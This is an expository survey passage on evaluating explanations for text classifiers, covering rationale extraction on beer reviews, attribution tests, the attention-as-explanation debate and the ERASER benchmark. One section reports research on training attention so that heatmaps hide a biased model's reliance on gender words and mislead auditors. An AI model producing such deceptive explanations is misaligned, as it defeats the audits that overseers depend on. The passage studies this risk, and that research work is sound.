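The labels still describe the text and not the model, so a faithful explanation can score low if the model predicts smell from remarks about colour. Lei and colleagues changed the training data to try to keep their models from relying on such remarks.

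### Separating the ratings

Across the collection, the average correlation between two ratings is 63.5%, and the highest is 79.1%, between taste and the overall score. A straight-line prediction from one rating therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other for the average pair, and 63% for taste and overall (the squares of the correlations). Lei and colleagues warned that such strong correlations could confuse a model trained directly on the full collection.

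Lei and colleagues therefore built a separate training set for each aspect. For smell, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the smell rating from the other four ratings, then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors. If the regression predicts 4.2 stars and the reviewer gave 4, the error is only 0.2 and the review is of little use. If the reviewer gave 2, the error is 2.2 and the review is added early, because a model can only get that rating right by finding what the reviewer wrote about the smell. They kept adding reviews until the correlation between the aspect ratings in the selected set rose sharply.

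This left a decorrelated subset of about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, 5% to 6% of the collection. Some correlation remained, and for taste it stayed above 50% with the overall score, so Lei and colleagues tested only appearance, smell and palate. The procedure also favours unusual reviews, in which one aspect is rated much higher or lower than the others would suggest. The scores below come from models trained on such reviews. Later work found that selectors often pick text about the wrong aspect when the ratings stay correlated.

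### How the selector and predictor work together

The model has two parts, both recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward. The selector processes the whole review in both directions and computes the probability of selecting each word. It then randomly assigns each word a 1 with that probability, or a 0 otherwise. These ones and zeros form a mask, *z*, where *zₜ* = 1 if word *t* is in the rationale.

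Lei and colleagues built two versions of the selector. The independent version makes a separate draw for each word, with probabilities that depend on the full text. In the recurrent version, the probabilities also depend on which earlier words it has selected. This helps it pick whole phrases and avoid selecting the same word again later in the review.

The predictor then receives only the words with a 1 and computes a rating from them. During training, the model compares this rating, *ŷ*, with the reviewer's rating *y* and adds two penalties:

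cost(*z*) = (*ŷ* − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ *zₜ* + λ₂ Σ |*zₜ* − *zₜ₋₁*|

Minimising the squared error favours rationales that are sufficient for the prediction. The first penalty increases with the number of selected words. Without it, the selector could pass on the whole review, which would make the model an ordinary classifier. The second penalty increases with the number of switches between selected and unselected text, so it favours unbroken phrases.

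Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. With λ₁ at 0.0003, five adjacent words in the middle of a review add a penalty of 5 × 0.0003 for length and 2 × 0.0006 for the two switches, or 0.0027. Five isolated words involve ten switches, which raises the penalty to 0.0075. With ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best network reading full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087. The penalty for five scattered words can therefore be nearly as large as the average squared error in the rating.

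Training the predictor is straightforward because its output changes smoothly with its weights. The selector is harder to train because it either keeps or drops each word. A slight change to its weights usually leaves a sampled mask unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would provide a gradient, but a review of about average length, 145 words, has 2¹⁴⁵ masks (more than 10⁴³), which is too many to compute.

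Lei and colleagues instead estimated the slope from a few sampled masks, using a technique from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. It rests on the identity

∇ E[cost(*z*)] = E[cost(*z*) ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*)]

where *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the selector draws mask *z* for review *x*, E is the average over masks, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the selector's weights. The probability changes smoothly even though the mask does not. Training can thus draw a mask, run the predictor on it, compute the cost, and use that single number to adjust the probability of drawing the mask again.

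A text of one word shows why this works and why it is noisy. Suppose the selector picks the word with probability *p* = 0.5, and the loss is 0.02 with the word and 0.06 without it. The expected loss is 0.06 − 0.04*p*, so its slope is −0.04 and training should raise *p*. If the draw includes the word, the estimated slope is 0.02 × (1/0.5) = +0.04. If the draw leaves it out, the estimate is 0.06 × (−1/0.5) = −0.12. The two estimates average to the true slope of −0.04. But after a single draw that includes the word, training would lower *p*, even though including the word gives the smaller loss. These errors cancel out over many draws, though Lei and colleagues noted that methods for reducing the noise could make training more stable.

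### What the test found

Lei and colleagues measured precision, here the share of selected words that lie in sentences labelled with the target aspect. They compared their two selectors with two simpler systems. The first was a support vector machine, a linear model that gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a fixed weight. Its rationale was the words and pairs in the review with the highest weights. The second was an attention model, a neural network that computes a weight for each word and bases its prediction on a weighted average over the whole text. Its rationale was the words with the largest weights. Lei and colleagues made all the systems select about the same amount of text.

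| System | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent selector | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Share of text selected | 13% (recurrent selector: 14%) | 7% | 7% |

In a review of average length, 7% is about ten words. For smell, all ten would usually come from the right sentences, while for palate about two of the ten would come from other sentences.

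The linear model scores low because it gives "excellent" the same weight in a sentence about colour as in one about smell, unless the neighbouring word shows which is meant. The neural networks process each word in its context and can learn to treat the two uses differently.

Lei and colleagues do not report how well random selection would score, but a later set of marks gives a rough idea. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) had five students highlight short phrases that were sufficient to support a review's label. On average, the phrases covered 17% of the text for appearance, 14% for smell and 10% for palate. Whole sentences would cover more, so random words should score somewhat above these figures in Lei and colleagues' test. The linear model's 21.6% for smell may therefore be close to chance, while the selectors' scores are far above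 it.

Lei and colleagues used no sentence labels in training. They stopped training where the objective was lowest on a separate set of reviews, which also had no sentence labels. The precision of the smell selectors, which they tracked during training, was low at first but became high after a few passes through the data. On decorrelated reviews, the ratings and the two penalties were therefore enough to train the selector to find the right part of the text.

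Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) reproduced the result in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. Their reimplementation of the recurrent model reached precision of 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. They then replaced the all-or-nothing draws with draws from a distribution they called HardKuma, which can return exactly 0, exactly 1 or a value in between. Because the drawn value varies smoothly with the selector's weights, training can use ordinary gradients. With the same share of text selected, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. At least part of the weaker result for palate therefore came from how the original selector learned rather than from the reviews.

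A rationale also has to support the prediction. In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues trained the model on 220,000 reviews to predict all the ratings at once. Even when it selected few words, its error was close to that of a network reading full reviews. The result was similar on AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, where the task was to find earlier questions that resembled a new one. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is high when the true matches are near the top. Rationales with about 12% of the words scored 54.6%, compared with 53.0% for the full body of the question and 60.0% for its title. The extracts were useful summaries, but the forum has no labels for evidence, so this experiment cannot show whether they contained the right words.

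### What counts as a correct word

The precision score is lenient because a word counts as correct if it lies anywhere in a sentence about the target aspect. The review that opens Lei and colleagues' paper describes the aroma as "what i think an amber ale should be", and a selector that picked only "what i think an" would score 100% for smell. When a sentence has two labels, even words about the other aspect count as correct, so "awful" in "lovely colour, awful smell" would count as evidence for the appearance rating. Lei and colleagues themselves note that their model selects words while the labels apply to sentences.

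Another test of a rationale is whether a person can use it. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes an experiment in which people saw reviews with all but the selected words blocked out, and had to guess both the aspect and whether the opinion was good or bad. "Aroma is" would be enough to guess the aspect but not the opinion, yet its precision score would be no lower than that of "awful aroma".

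The layout of the reviews may also make the right sentences easier to find. Many reviewers put headings such as "smell:" or "a:" (for appearance) before each part. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes these patterns and uses them to extract the passages on appearance, yielding about 15,000 reviews of that aspect alone. A selector could likewise learn to pick words that follow the right heading. That is a sensible way to find the evidence in a review with headings, but high precision on such reviews gives less reason to expect high precision on continuous prose.

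The score does not include recall, the share of the evidence that the selector found. If a reviewer praises a beer's colour in one sentence and complains about its thin foam in another, a selector that picks only the praise gets a precision of 100%, even though it misses half of what the reviewer thought of the appearance. But sentence labels are a poor basis for measuring recall, because a good rationale leaves out most of the words even in a relevant sentence, and each omitted word would lower its recall. A fair measure requires people to mark the particular words that provide the evidence.

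### Hotel reviews and marked phrases

Bao and colleagues collected marks of this kind for hotel reviews as well as beer reviews. Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010) had originally gathered the hotel reviews from TripAdvisor for *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, to infer what a reviewer thought of each aspect from the review's text and overall rating. Their sample review, like a beer review, mixes praise and complaint about different things. It begins "Lovely location, however, for 820 euros this was really bad value" and goes on to the room and the service.

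Bao and colleagues used the ratings for location, cleanliness and service, labelling those above 3 positive and those below 3 negative. For each aspect, the students marked 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and could reverse a label they thought was wrong. On average, they marked 13.4 of 157 tokens for location, 13.2 of 149 for cleanliness and 17.5 of 155 for service. Bao and colleagues wanted the marks as extra guidance for classifiers with few training examples, but the marks can also serve as a reference for testing rationales.

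*FR* (2022), a paper on a later selector-predictor model, reports how well a model of the same type as Lei and colleagues' scores against marked words in hotel reviews. These scores are much lower than the beer results.

| Aspect | Correct labels | Text selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 97.5% | 8.8% | 46.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Service | 97.5% | 11.0% | 34.2% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
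| Cleanliness | 96.0% | 10.5% | 29.1% | 34.6% | 31.6% |

The model labelled nearly every review correctly, but people had marked fewer than half of the words it selected. The unmarked words could have come from sentences about other aspects, from sentences about the right aspect, or from both, so the low figures do not show how often the model chose the wrong aspect. If a selector picked a 25-word sentence about the location and annotators had marked 12 of its words, its precision would be 48% by this rule and 100% by the rule for beer reviews. The reviews and the training data also differ, so stricter scoring alone may not explain the gap between 96% and 46%.

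### Different systems, different models

Even with finer marks, one could not use Lei and colleagues' table to rank explanation methods, because each row describes a separately trained model and a rationale taken from that model. A system can score higher because its explanations are better or because its model relies less on the wrong sentences. One could compare LIME and integrated gradients without this problem by applying both to the same classifier.

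The three kinds of rationale also differ in how they relate to the predictions. In the recurrent selector's model for smell, about 95% of what the predictor read came from sentences about smell. The attention model predicts from the whole review, including low-weight words left out of its rationale. Its 88.4% figure therefore covers only the most heavily weighted 7% of the text, not whatever the model took from the other 93%.

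For the linear model, an accurate explanation may have received a low score. The marked words come directly from the weights the model uses to predict. If a high weight on "excellent" raises the predicted smell rating wherever the word appears, then marking "excellent" in a sentence about the colour correctly shows what the model did. On that reading, the precision of 21.6% reflects a fault in the classifier much more than in the explanation.

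## Stitched documents and the dispute over attention, 2018 to 2020

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) applied several attribution methods to the same classifiers. Their two tests need no annotators, because the way each text is constructed determines the reference answer.

### Stitched documents and distant subjects

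For the stitched-document test, Poerner and colleagues trained five networks to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and five more to sort posts from 20 internet discussion groups by group. They then cut the test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. A stitched document might contain a sentence about Middle East politics next to one about cars. If the network assigns the document to the Middle East group, the word that the explanation method scores highest for that class should be in a sentence from that group. A method's accuracy is the share of documents in which this happens.

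The agreement test relies on the rule that an English verb agrees in number with its subject, which can be many words away. After "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", the next verb must be plural because of "children", although "telescope" is closer. Four networks read Wikipedia sentences up to the verb and predicted its number with about 99% accuracy. In each of the roughly 1.4 million correct cases, an explanation method should give the subject the highest score.

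The methods included LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. It runs the classifier on 3,000 stretches of the text, each between one and six words long, instead of hiding random words. The table shows each method's lowest and highest accuracy across the networks when it explains the raw class score.

| Method | Yelp | Discussion groups | Verb's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
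| Gradient norm | 61–70% | 25–79% | 19–63% |
| Gradient times input | 77–88% | 59–89% | 56–81% |
| Integrated gradients | 84–90% | 60–89% | 78–90% |
| Occlusion, one word | 61–84% | 60–82% | 85–91% |
| Relevance propagation | 84–92% | 79–89% | 86–91% |
| DeepLIFT | 85–94% | 78–89% | 85–91% |
| LIMSSE | 91–94% | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| Random word | 66–70% | 19–22% | 27% |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66–67% |

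The gradient norm did no better than random choice on Yelp. Since its scores have no sign, a complaint can rank as high as praise in the explanation of a positive label. LIMSSE did best on most of the stitched documents, but on the agreement test it did about as well as always choosing the word before the verb. It gives the classifier at most six words at a time, so it cannot detect the influence of a subject far from the verb. Poerner and colleagues recommend relevance propagation and DeepLIFT for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only where short phrases are enough to decide the label.

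The results also depended on whether the method explained the raw score or the probability. For one type of network, switching to the probability raised the result for gradient times input from 86% to 95% on Yelp but lowered it from 89% to 81% on the discussion groups.

### Whether the networks used the expected text

These accuracies measure faithfulness only if the network used the text where the test expects the evidence to be, which is often doubtful in the stitched documents. As Poerner and colleagues acknowledge, a positive review can contain a complaint and almost certainly contains neutral sentences. If a complaint from a positive review leads the network to label a document negative, a faithful explanation will mark the complaint and get no credit. A method that instead marks a neutral word like "lunch" will get credit if the word comes from a negative review.

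The discussion groups give some idea of how often the assumption fails. For 14% to 20% of the stitched documents, the network chose a group that none of the ten sentences came from. Poerner and colleagues discarded these documents, although the network must have based its predictions on something in the text. Ten sentences drawn evenly from 20 groups would cover about eight of them, so a group picked at random would match one of the sentences about 40% of the time. Some of the remaining documents probably matched by luck, in which case even a perfect explanation method would score below 100%.

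The assumption is safer in the agreement test, because only the subject reliably determines the verb's number. It can still fail when other words also indicate the number. In "few if any events in history", "few" already signals a plural, and when every noun before the verb is plural, a network could use any of them.

Poerner and colleagues used wrong predictions for a check that doesn't depend on the verb's subject. When a network wrongly predicted a plural verb, for example, they expected an explanation method's top-ranked word to be a plural noun, since such a noun could have misled the network. The top word from relevance propagation met this expectation in 52% to 63% of about 20,000 errors, compared with 12% or 13% for a random word.

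Poerner and colleagues argue that their imperfect reference answers make the absolute scores unreliable but still allow comparisons between methods. Those comparisons are valid only if the imperfections affect all methods equally. A method that tends to select obvious words of praise and complaint might lose fewer points than one that accurately identifies the unexpected evidence a network uses.

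Human annotations can also miss evidence that a network uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the discussion-group collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could well learn to associate it with that topic. Relevance propagation marked the name in one such post, but the human annotator did not.

### Asking people to guess the prediction

Deletion tests avoid assumptions about where the evidence should be, but they don't show whether an explanation helps anyone. Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared deletion results with human evaluation. The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or sorted posts into Christianity and atheism groups. Nguyen deleted words in order of the scores each explanation method gave them until the predicted label changed. For a small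 neural network on film reviews, this required deleting 68% of the words in random order, 20% with LIME using 500 samples, and 6% to 7% with LIME using 5,000 samples, one-word deletion scores or signed gradients.

Crowdworkers then saw the texts with the 10 or 20 highest-scoring words highlighted and were asked to guess the network's label, even if they thought it was wrong. On film reviews, they guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlights, 80% with the smaller LIME sample and 85% to 87% with the three stronger methods. On average, methods that did well on deletion also helped people guess the label.

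The connection was weaker for individual texts. Nguyen correlated the share of workers who guessed correctly with the average fall in the predicted probability as the top ten words were removed one by one. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 for film reviews, and the correlation for one class of correctly labelled posts was −0.16.

One post from the atheism group shows how the two measures can give different results. The network confidently assigned it to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "seminary" and "question", and deleting a few of them changed the label. The highlights therefore passed the deletion test, but the workers saw that the post was about atheism and guessed that label. A reader had no way of knowing that the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity group.

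In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested nine methods, including two random baselines, on three tasks that people might use explanations for. The texts were Amazon reviews and abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Participants' confident answers scored 1 point if correct and −1 if wrong, and their unsure answers scored 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong.

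One task was to guess the network's prediction from only the three highest-scoring words or phrases. LIME averaged 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts. Relevance propagation with single words averaged 0.13 on the reviews and 0.26 on the abstracts, where random phrases did slightly better, at 0.29. LIME also worked on reviews the network misclassified, scoring 0.64, while relevance propagation scored −0.01.

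These results don't contradict relevance propagation's good performance in Poerner and colleagues' tests, because a word can come from the right sentence, or have influenced the network, and still give a reader little information on its own. Showing phrases instead of single words raised relevance propagation's score to 0.26 on reviews and 0.44 on abstracts.

The explanations were much less useful for finding a bad model. Participants saw highlights from two networks that had predicted the same label and chose the more reasonable network. On the reviews, one network had an F1 of 0.90 and the other 0.81. No method had an average score above 0.07 on the reviews or 0.12 on the abstracts, and on the reviews the best method was not significantly better than random highlights. When the highlights were otherwise comparable, participants tended to prefer the network with more highlighted text. In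 the last task, participants tried to work out the true label from an uncertain network's evidence for and against each class. The best average scores were 0.10 on the reviews and 0.17 on the abstracts.

### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

Many classifiers appeared to need no separate explanation method, because they already computed attention weights, like the attention model that Lei and colleagues tested on beer reviews. In the models at issue here, the weights *αₜ* are never negative, add up to 1 and apply to hidden states *hₜ*, the lists of numbers that an encoder computes for each token *t*. The prediction depends on the weighted average

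*h* = Σ *αₜhₜ*

Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital records, and on question answering and sentence pairs. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction.

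The first test compared how attention weights ranked the words in a text with the rankings from gradients and leave-one-out scores. For classifiers with a recurrent encoder, the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other much better than either did with the recurrent models' attention.

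Next, they left the hidden states alone and changed the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the weights they found were very different. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either set.

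Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. If the output layer multiplies the average by weights *θ*, then apart from a constant the score is

*θ* · *h* = Σ *αₜsₜ*, where *sₜ* = *θ* · *hₜ*

If three words have *s* values of −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, the score will be between −3.1 and −2.9 whatever the attention weights are. A recurrent encoder can produce similar values because each hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words. A model that attends to the hidden state for "was" may therefore be using information from "waste".

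Hospital records that indicated diabetes were an exception to this pattern. Shuffling the attention weights for these records changed the prediction considerably, probably because only a few words in a long record signal the disease. Jain and Wallace also noted that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the model might never produce the alternative weights.

### Removing the most attended parts

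Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They tested only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Their classifiers predicted question topics or review ratings and had five or ten classes.

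Removing the state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but the predicted class rarely changed. In models that assign attention to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of documents kept their class whether Serrano and Smith removed the top sentence or a random one. This may be partly because several sentences in a document, such as a question about sport, can each reveal the topic.

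Serrano and Smith therefore removed states in ranked order until the predicted class changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders that mix information between words, the gradient ranking took fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their result is harder to dismiss than the alternative heatmaps because it compares two rankings of the same states in the same model.

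### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those components and chosen new ones separately for each text. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 tokens, their search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output.

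Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every hidden state the same weight. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Changing the weights on such tasks shows little about attention, since the models hardly need it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models from eight random starting points and found that the weights for records without diabetes varied a great deal with the starting point alone, which makes the alternative weights for those records less remarkable.

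They then trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but it often worked. On IMDb, one adversary's attention weights were at a distance of 0.615 from the originals, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar distance.

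Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversaries' weights were as meaningful as the originals by using them to guide a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The table compares the F1 scores.

| Data | Original model | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, original attention | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
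| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful guides on all four data sets, while the adversary's were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, so ordinary attention had learned to pick out words that help predict the label. This result is better evidence about which words in the data predict the label than about whether attention weights faithfully describe a model's calculation. The adversary predicts from hidden states, which can carry information from other words, so its weights may accurately describe its own calculation and still be poor guides for a model that processes each word separately.

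### Training attention to hide evidence

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered what someone with a reason to hide a model's evidence could do. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they changed the training and not the finished weights, so the misleading heatmaps came from the models themselves. They chose words that the model needed for high accuracy and added a penalty for attending to them:

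penalty = −λ log(1 − *A*)

where *A* is the total attention on those words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when they receive half the attention and about 0.01 when they receive 1%.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, which Pruthi and colleagues selected so that gender helped predict the profession. Replacing the pronouns with neutral ones lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%, which showed that the model used the pronouns. When training penalized attention to words indicating gender, a recurrent model's attention to them fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, but its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In a second task, pronouns alone determined the label. Attention to them fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a per cent, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

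The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. Recurrent connections could copy information from penalised words into neighbouring hidden states, which the model could attend to without penalty. A model could also enlarge the numbers representing a penalised word. If a word's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01 but its numbers become 50 times as large, it contributes as much as before.

The method worked less well when film-review sentences appeared next to irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia. Hiding the attention to the reviews lowered a recurrent model's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. In the biography task, though, the altered heatmaps persuaded study participants that a biased model didn't rely on gender. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained a model therefore can't treat low attention to a word as proof that the model ignores it. The experiments don't show how often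 attention is misleading in models that nobody has manipulated.

### Whether there can be more than one explanation

Much of Jain and Wallace's disagreement with Wiegreffe and Pinter is about whether an explanation must be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace argue that the words "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, not the only one, so finding a second does not make the first false.

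Whether one explanation is enough depends on what it is used to claim. In a review where either "delicious" or "excellent" is enough for a positive label, marking only one of them identifies sufficient evidence but does not show that the label depended on it. A reader who wants an example of the evidence can accept any of several explanations, but someone contesting a prediction needs to know what would change it, and one of several possible heatmaps isn't enough for that. Jain and Wallace recognise that some users may accept sufficient evidence, but maintain that a model should highlight all plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that requiring a unique explanation makes sense if attention is supposed to show how inputs as a whole lead to outputs.

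Neither Pruthi and colleagues' result nor Serrano and Smith's comparison assumes that a prediction has only one valid explanation. Pruthi and colleagues' heatmaps leave out words that the model needed, so they are misleading either way. Serrano and Smith show only that another method often ranks decisive evidence higher.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants faithful scores for words use attribution methods, which were designed for that purpose. This advice is sensible for recurrent models, where attention applies to hidden states and not to words. But the results of attribution methods also conflict with one another, so anyone who follows the advice still has to choose which method to trust. A later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), described the debate over attention as unlikely to end soon. Researchers went on to test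 attention on beer reviews altered so that the evidence was known.

### Attention compared with human judgement

If an explanation only has to be plausible, human judgement is the right reference. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, had already compared machine attention with human judgements on 100 audiobook reviews containing 1,662 sentences. Reviewers had rated the story, the narrator's performance and the audiobook overall. For each sentence and aspect, at least four crowdworkers judged how well the sentence explained the rating, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "very well". A sentence that merely listed the characters was not supposed to count as explaining the story rating, although it was about the story. This rule is stricter than the one for the beer reviews, where any sentence about the right aspect counted.

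The attention model learned from 50,000 other reviews and their ratings, without any sentence judgements. Pappas and Popescu-Belis converted its weights to the same five-step scale. On sentences where the workers' answers were most reliable, the converted weights matched those answers over 60% of the time for performance, 33% for story and 26% for overall quality. Random guessing would match 20% of the time.

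Counting neighbouring steps as correct raised the figures to 71%, 43% and 52%. But a random guess falls within one step of the right answer 40% of the time if that answer is at either end of the scale, and 60% if it is in the middle. Only the result for performance is clearly better than chance by this measure. The reliable subsets were also small, with about 200 sentences for performance, 116 for story and 66 for overall quality.

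Pappas and Popescu-Belis then replaced some of the workers' answers with the model's and measured how much the answers varied. By this test, the model was comparable to qualified judges for story and overall quality but not for performance, the aspect where its labels had matched best. The workers agreed more about performance, so a model could match their majority answer fairly often and still be the least reliable judge.

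## Benchmarks built on human rationales, 2020 onward

The comparison on audiobook reviews used judgements that people gave for that one experiment. From 2020, researchers could test explanations on a shared benchmark of texts in which people had already marked the evidence. Annotators had made some of these marks years earlier to help train classifiers, and marks made for that purpose have gaps that matter when explanations are tested against them.

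### Marks collected for training

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) tried to train classifiers with fewer labelled texts. Annotators already have to find reasons for labelling a film review as positive, so the researchers asked them to highlight the phrases that gave those reasons, which they called rationales. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 phrases in each.

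Zaidan and colleagues deleted a highlighted phrase from a review and trained a linear classifier to be less confident about the shortened copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Accuracy still reached 91.7% when only half of the reviews had highlights.

Annotators had to mark enough text to support the label convincingly, but they could skim plot summaries and did not have to mark all the supporting text. In a smaller study, four annotators each marked an average of 5.02 to 11.36 phrases per review. Of the phrases marked by the annotator who chose the fewest, 91.4% overlapped with a phrase marked by at least one other annotator, compared with 75.5% for the annotator who chose the most. In four cases, two annotators marked overlapping phrases in support of opposite labels. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws,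 the movie all comes together".

*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) presents a statistical model in which an annotator knows the right weights for the classifier but chooses rationale phrases partly at random.

### The seven data sets of ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues put these film reviews and six other collections into a common format for the ERASER benchmark. The table gives the average text length and the share of each text that annotators marked in the validation data.

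| Data set | Task | Tokens | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.4% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 7.1% |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 7.5% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 21.6% |
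| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 18.5% |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 27.1% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 25.6% |

In most collections, annotators marked whole sentences, but in the film reviews they marked phrases. In e-SNLI, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence if the two sentences contradicted each other, but for neutral pairs they could only highlight words in the second sentence. A method that marks words in the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the model relied on those words.

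Some of the marks were incomplete, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive ones for part of the data. Two fluent English speakers marked film reviews, crowdworkers marked BoolQ articles, and four medical professionals marked trial reports, spending an average of 31 minutes on each. In film reviews, the exhaustive marks covered 19.1% of the text and the ordinary marks covered 7.45%. In trial reports, the figures were 4.47% and 1.38%. The two sets of marks cover different documents, so the comparison is approximate. If the ordinary marks are a subset of the full evidence, a method that selected exactly the full evidence in a film review would have a precision of only about 39% (7.45 / 19.1) against the ordinary marks.

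Annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER. The figures for film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI overstate agreement because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks.

ERASER's overlap scores, which count either single tokens or whole stretches of text, can also rank models differently. On film reviews, a selector-predictor model like Lei and colleagues', trained on labels alone, had an F1 of 0.322 for tokens and 0.012 for stretches. It found a fair number of the right words but almost never a whole phrase. Training the selector on human marks raised the stretch score to 0.124 but lowered the token score to 0.285. On five of the seven data sets, the selector trained on labels alone scored zero on both.

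### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Overlap with human marks measures plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues added two scores that use only the model's output. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing it greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class. It also has low sufficiency, because that probability hardly drops when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness was developed from the contrast examples that Zaidan and colleagues made by deleting phrases.

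Suppose a classifier gives "superb acting and a gripping plot, but far too long" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb acting" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "superb acting", "gripping plot" | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| "too long" | 0.97 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.70 |

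"Superb acting" is nearly enough on its own for the model to make its prediction, but its comprehensiveness is low because the praise for the plot remains when it is removed. Adding "gripping plot" to the rationale raises comprehensiveness. Sufficiency then becomes negative, since the model is more confident without the complaint "too long". That complaint scores poorly on both measures when used as the rationale by itself.

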